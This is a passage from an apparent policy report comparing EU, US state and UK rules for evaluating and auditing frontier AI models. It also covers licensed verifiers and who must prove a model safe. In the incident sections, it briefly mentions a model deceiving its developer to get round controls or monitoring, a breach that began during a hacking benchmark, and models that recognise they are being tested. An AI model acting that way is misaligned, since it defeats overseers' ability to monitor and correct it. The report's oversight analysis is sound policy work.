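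- **The signatory can't find an evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. A law can't demand evaluators who don't exist, but the exception has no end date, so a lasting shortage could excuse companies for years.

The Code also gives outsiders some rights after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-safety exception applies. They must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. This protection is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it covers only evaluators whom a company has accepted.

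The Commission could not enforce any of these duties during their first year. That period ended on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that the AI Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Corrective measures can include withdrawing a model from the market. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models before release, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

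So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the summer's accidents as the first real test of the rules. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

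Those accidents had already exposed a weakness in the first use, learning about risks. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The Commission can use its new powers to ask about a breach it knows about, but it still depends on developers to report incidents promptly.

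### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days.

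The final text of New York's RAISE Act, printed in a January bill (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does too. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

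| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| At or before release | Public summary of risk assessments, their results and any role of outside evaluators | Same | Same |
| During internal use | Summary of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, to the state's emergency management agency |
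| After a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of these laws prescribes a particular test or a passing result. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to involve any. The penalties are small for companies of this size. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of the revenue at which the main duties begin, though a company could commit several violations.

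The summaries of risk from internal use are more novel, because they give state officials information about models that the public can't yet use. Developers must submit them every three months unless they have another reasonable schedule. California lets developers set that schedule themselves, but in New York the state office has to agree to it. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. Developers write the summaries, and the laws don't specify their contents or expressly let officials demand the underlying tests. Officials may therefore struggle to compare two companies' summaries or notice what's missing from either.

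Incident reports could fill some of these gaps, but the laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and began during a hacking benchmark. It arguably fits the fourth kind, but a company could plausibly treat a similar breach as not reportable in any of the three states. The public will also learn slowly about the incidents that companies do report, because the first anonymised annual summaries are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

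New York's law was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version forbade large developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act also lacks the third-party audit and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the Act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

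New York's new office can write rules, including further reporting requirements, a power that California lacks. It could therefore specify what a summary of internal risk must contain without waiting for the legislature. Large developers also need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The office does not judge whether the model is safe.

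California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report dangers. Outside auditors and embedded evaluators are not employees of the developer, so if they want to warn the government about an unreleased model, they would have to rely on other laws or on a contract with the company for protection.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

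The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but may not make the payment depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent, have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards. It can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer may require the auditor to work on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

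The auditor's report must:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, disclosure and truthful statements;
- describe any material departures and recommend improvements;
- assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority;
- disclose the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act entitles those officials only to a report "with redactions", although it also provides for cases where they hold a full copy. If the most important evidence is redacted as a trade secret, they may know little more than the public does.

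Several of these terms are still vague. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit the company. Auditors do not need approval from any state body. They also have no generally accepted standards for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous, which is why Cotra objects to the word "audit".

The biggest limitation is the scope of the audit, which can correctly find that a developer followed its own framework even when its model endangers the public. Suppose the framework promises that staff will test each model for biological risk and that a senior officer will review the results. The auditor finds the test records and the officer's signature, and concludes that the company complied. But the testers used a small token budget, and a more thorough test would have shown that the model could help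 make a weapon.

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague, because a developer that adds a measurable target for its safeguards can be fined for missing it. SaferAI found no such target in any framework it scored.

A compliance audit could still catch a company that skipped a promised evaluation or quietly stopped reviewing warnings, and companies have broken promises of this kind. The rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives the auditor a reason to compare public claims with private evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2". The audit could be more useful if Illinois specified what frameworks must contain, much as the EU's Code does, because the auditor could then measure every company against the same requirements.

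Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because large developers operate in all of them. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork. The laws' shared definitions support the view that they form a national standard, though the audit requirement is the main exception. The standard may not last, because the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. A White House order aims to limit such regulation through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Illinois would let a developer comply through federal rules instead, but only if those rules require an equivalent audit.

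### Government testing bodies

The best-known government testers have less legal power than the AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

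| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A government department's general authority; no statute of its own | Executive action within an existing agency | The AI Act |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Reports from developers, and a power to demand access |
| Publication | Its own findings, subject to agreements with developers | Its own findings, subject to agreements with developers | Subject to the Act's rules on confidential information |
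| What it can compel | Nothing | Nothing | Information, model access and corrective measures |

In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements let a government start testing without waiting for a law, and companies may share more with a testing body that can't fine them. But a company can decline to share a model or share it too late. Both institutes can test public models without permission, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but by then people are already using them.

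Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They can work with intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and they don't need a developer's fees. The UK institute's December test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much technical skill such a body can build without the power to compel developers. But the institute does not aim to declare any system safe, and it has no authority to hold back one it considers dangerous. Governments can also change the priorities of a body without its own statute more easily than they can repeal a law.

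Giving these bodies a right of access would solve only part of the problem. A regulator that could also block a release would need to defend its decision in court, so it would have to set standards in advance and give companies a chance to reply. Companies might also cooperate less with its staff. Keeping the testers separate from the officials who impose penalties could limit this loss of cooperation, but the testers would still need a duty to pass on serious findings.

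### Proposals for licensed verifiers

Many American lawmakers would rather license private evaluators, which they call independent verification organisations, than build a large public testing agency. A government body would check an organisation's expertise, methods and independence, and could withdraw the licence if standards fell. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists most of the measures below, with their status in October 2026.

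| Measure | Status | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | The state designates verifiers; no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Pilot with up to five verifiers; companies can use a favourable assessment as evidence in civil cases |
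| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Study of whether verifiers would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence, which the state could revoke |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Verifiers licensed by CAISI audit frontier models twice a year; federal law overrides some state rules |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department assess very large developers every six months |
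| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 2026 | Permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department; penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day |

California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California State Senate. CIO Dive reports that it sets out how verifiers can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while the companion bill sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for auditors. Together they could create a supply of credible evaluators before anyone has to hire one, but because the scheme is voluntary, it will mostly attract companies that expect to pass.

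The two federal proposals for licensed verifiers would create demand for their services. Twice-yearly assessments would suit the pace of the industry better than Illinois's annual audit, though companies could still release several models between assessments. The Senate bill's daily penalties, as reported by Mills, would be much harder for companies to absorb than Illinois's, because a single violation would reach Illinois's maximum after 12 days. None of the three has become law, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

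The Great American AI Act would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Without this protection, a developer could use the cost of a lawsuit to silence a small evaluator. But the same protection would cover a careless verifier that approved a dangerous model. A narrower rule could protect honest criticism of a company while leaving verifiers liable for serious negligence.

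A licence alone does not give an evaluator enough evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations* quotes a warning that a verifier who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". It proposes that an independent arbitrator make binding decisions when a company refuses access. It also proposes letting verifiers return a finding of insufficient evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. The second proposal seems especially valuable because it works even when a refusal is legitimate. A company could protect a trade secret, but it would not get a favourable verdict on a claim that depended on the secret.

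Regulators also need a way to recognise a good verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, and notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Until evaluations improve, regulators could license verifiers to check only the narrow factual claims that auditors can already check, though this would not resolve the problems of who chooses and pays the auditor.

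### Who has to prove what

Most of these rules let a developer continue until someone finds a reason to stop it. Some campaigners who fear human extinction from AI argue that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side:

1. Leading experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it.
2. When informed people reasonably disagree about whether a project could kill everyone, the project should stop until its developers show that it won't.
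3. Evaluation regimes start from the opposite assumption. Development continues unless a third party demonstrates that a particular model is dangerous.
4. Evaluators can miss a danger, and they accept that their tests can't establish safety.
5. The public therefore bears the risk whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

The critics add that evaluators depend on developers for access, and that testing uses money and talent that could go into campaigning for stricter laws. In their view, evaluations reassure politicians while leaving companies free to continue.

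Defenders reply that a law restricting dangerous models needs people who can identify them. If competent evaluators already exist, lawmakers only have to make their work compulsory. Defenders also point out that in most legal systems an activity is lawful until legislators ban it, so campaigners have to persuade the public of the danger anyway, and test results can help. This is a good answer to the charge that evaluations are useless, but a weaker one to the fifth step, because it doesn't say what should happen to a model while the evidence remains unclear.

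US drug law shows how the opposite rule can work. Manufacturers have had to give regulators evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it since 1938, and evidence that it works since 1962. The first reform followed a poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the second followed the birth defects that thalidomide caused around 1960. Companies also need clearance before they test a new drug on people. The equivalent for AI would be requiring developers to get permission before they use a model internally, or even before they train it.

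The comparison also shows why the rule would be hard to apply to AI. Unlike a drug, a frontier model may recognise that it is being tested, and its developer can change its tools or safeguards the day after approval. Testing a drug on thousands of patients can reveal its common harms, but thousands of clean runs of a model can't rule out a rare catastrophe. No developer could prove that a frontier model could not cause a catastrophe, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. Some supporters of the rule would welcome a ban. Others would accept a lower standard, such as convincing evidence that the risk is below a set limit, but regulators would first need a credible way to estimate the risk.

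Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and tests expose 6 of the 10 with no false alarms. If the public has to show that a model is dangerous, companies release the other 4 dangerous models and all 90 safe ones. If companies instead have to show that a model is safe, they might make a convincing case for 27 of the safe models and, by mistake, for 1 of the dangerous ones. This stricter rule prevents 3 dangerous releases but holds back 63 safe models, or 21 for each dangerous release it prevents. That is far too many if "dangerous" means a modest rise in fraud, but easily justified if it means a serious chance of a pandemic. Better tests would improve results under both rules by exposing more dangerous models and helping companies make a case for more of the safe ones.

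Regulators can also choose a rule between these extremes. The main options differ in what happens when evidence is inconclusive.

| Rule | When the evidence is inconclusive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government must show an imminent catastrophe | Development continues | A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress |
| Regulator must have a serious, substantiated concern | The regulator can investigate and order mitigation | The EU's AI Act |
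| Developer must show adequate protection once it can't rule out a dangerous capability | Work stops or continues under stricter controls | OpenAI's treatment of Astra, under its own policy |
| Developer must show safety before proceeding | Work stops | US drug approval |

According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, Anthropic's draft would let the government act only when an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. This limit would prevent officials from blocking models on weak grounds. But by the time evaluators can show that a danger is imminent, it may be too late to stop it, especially if the developer is already using the model internally.

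The third rule is probably the most practical basis for legislation. It does not affect ordinary models, and it puts the burden on the developer when tests give a specific reason for concern. It also gives developers a reason to test better, since a convincing negative result frees them from the extra controls. But the developer currently decides whether it can rule a capability out, so the rule would need an independent body with access to the evidence and the authority to disagree.

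The burden could also depend on whether a company can reverse its decision. For a model that stays on the company's own computers, a regulator might accept some uncertainty and require close monitoring. Weights cannot be recalled once they are published or stolen, so there is a stronger case for requiring a developer to show adequate safety before it publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and adequate security before it trains a model that would be dangerous if stolen.
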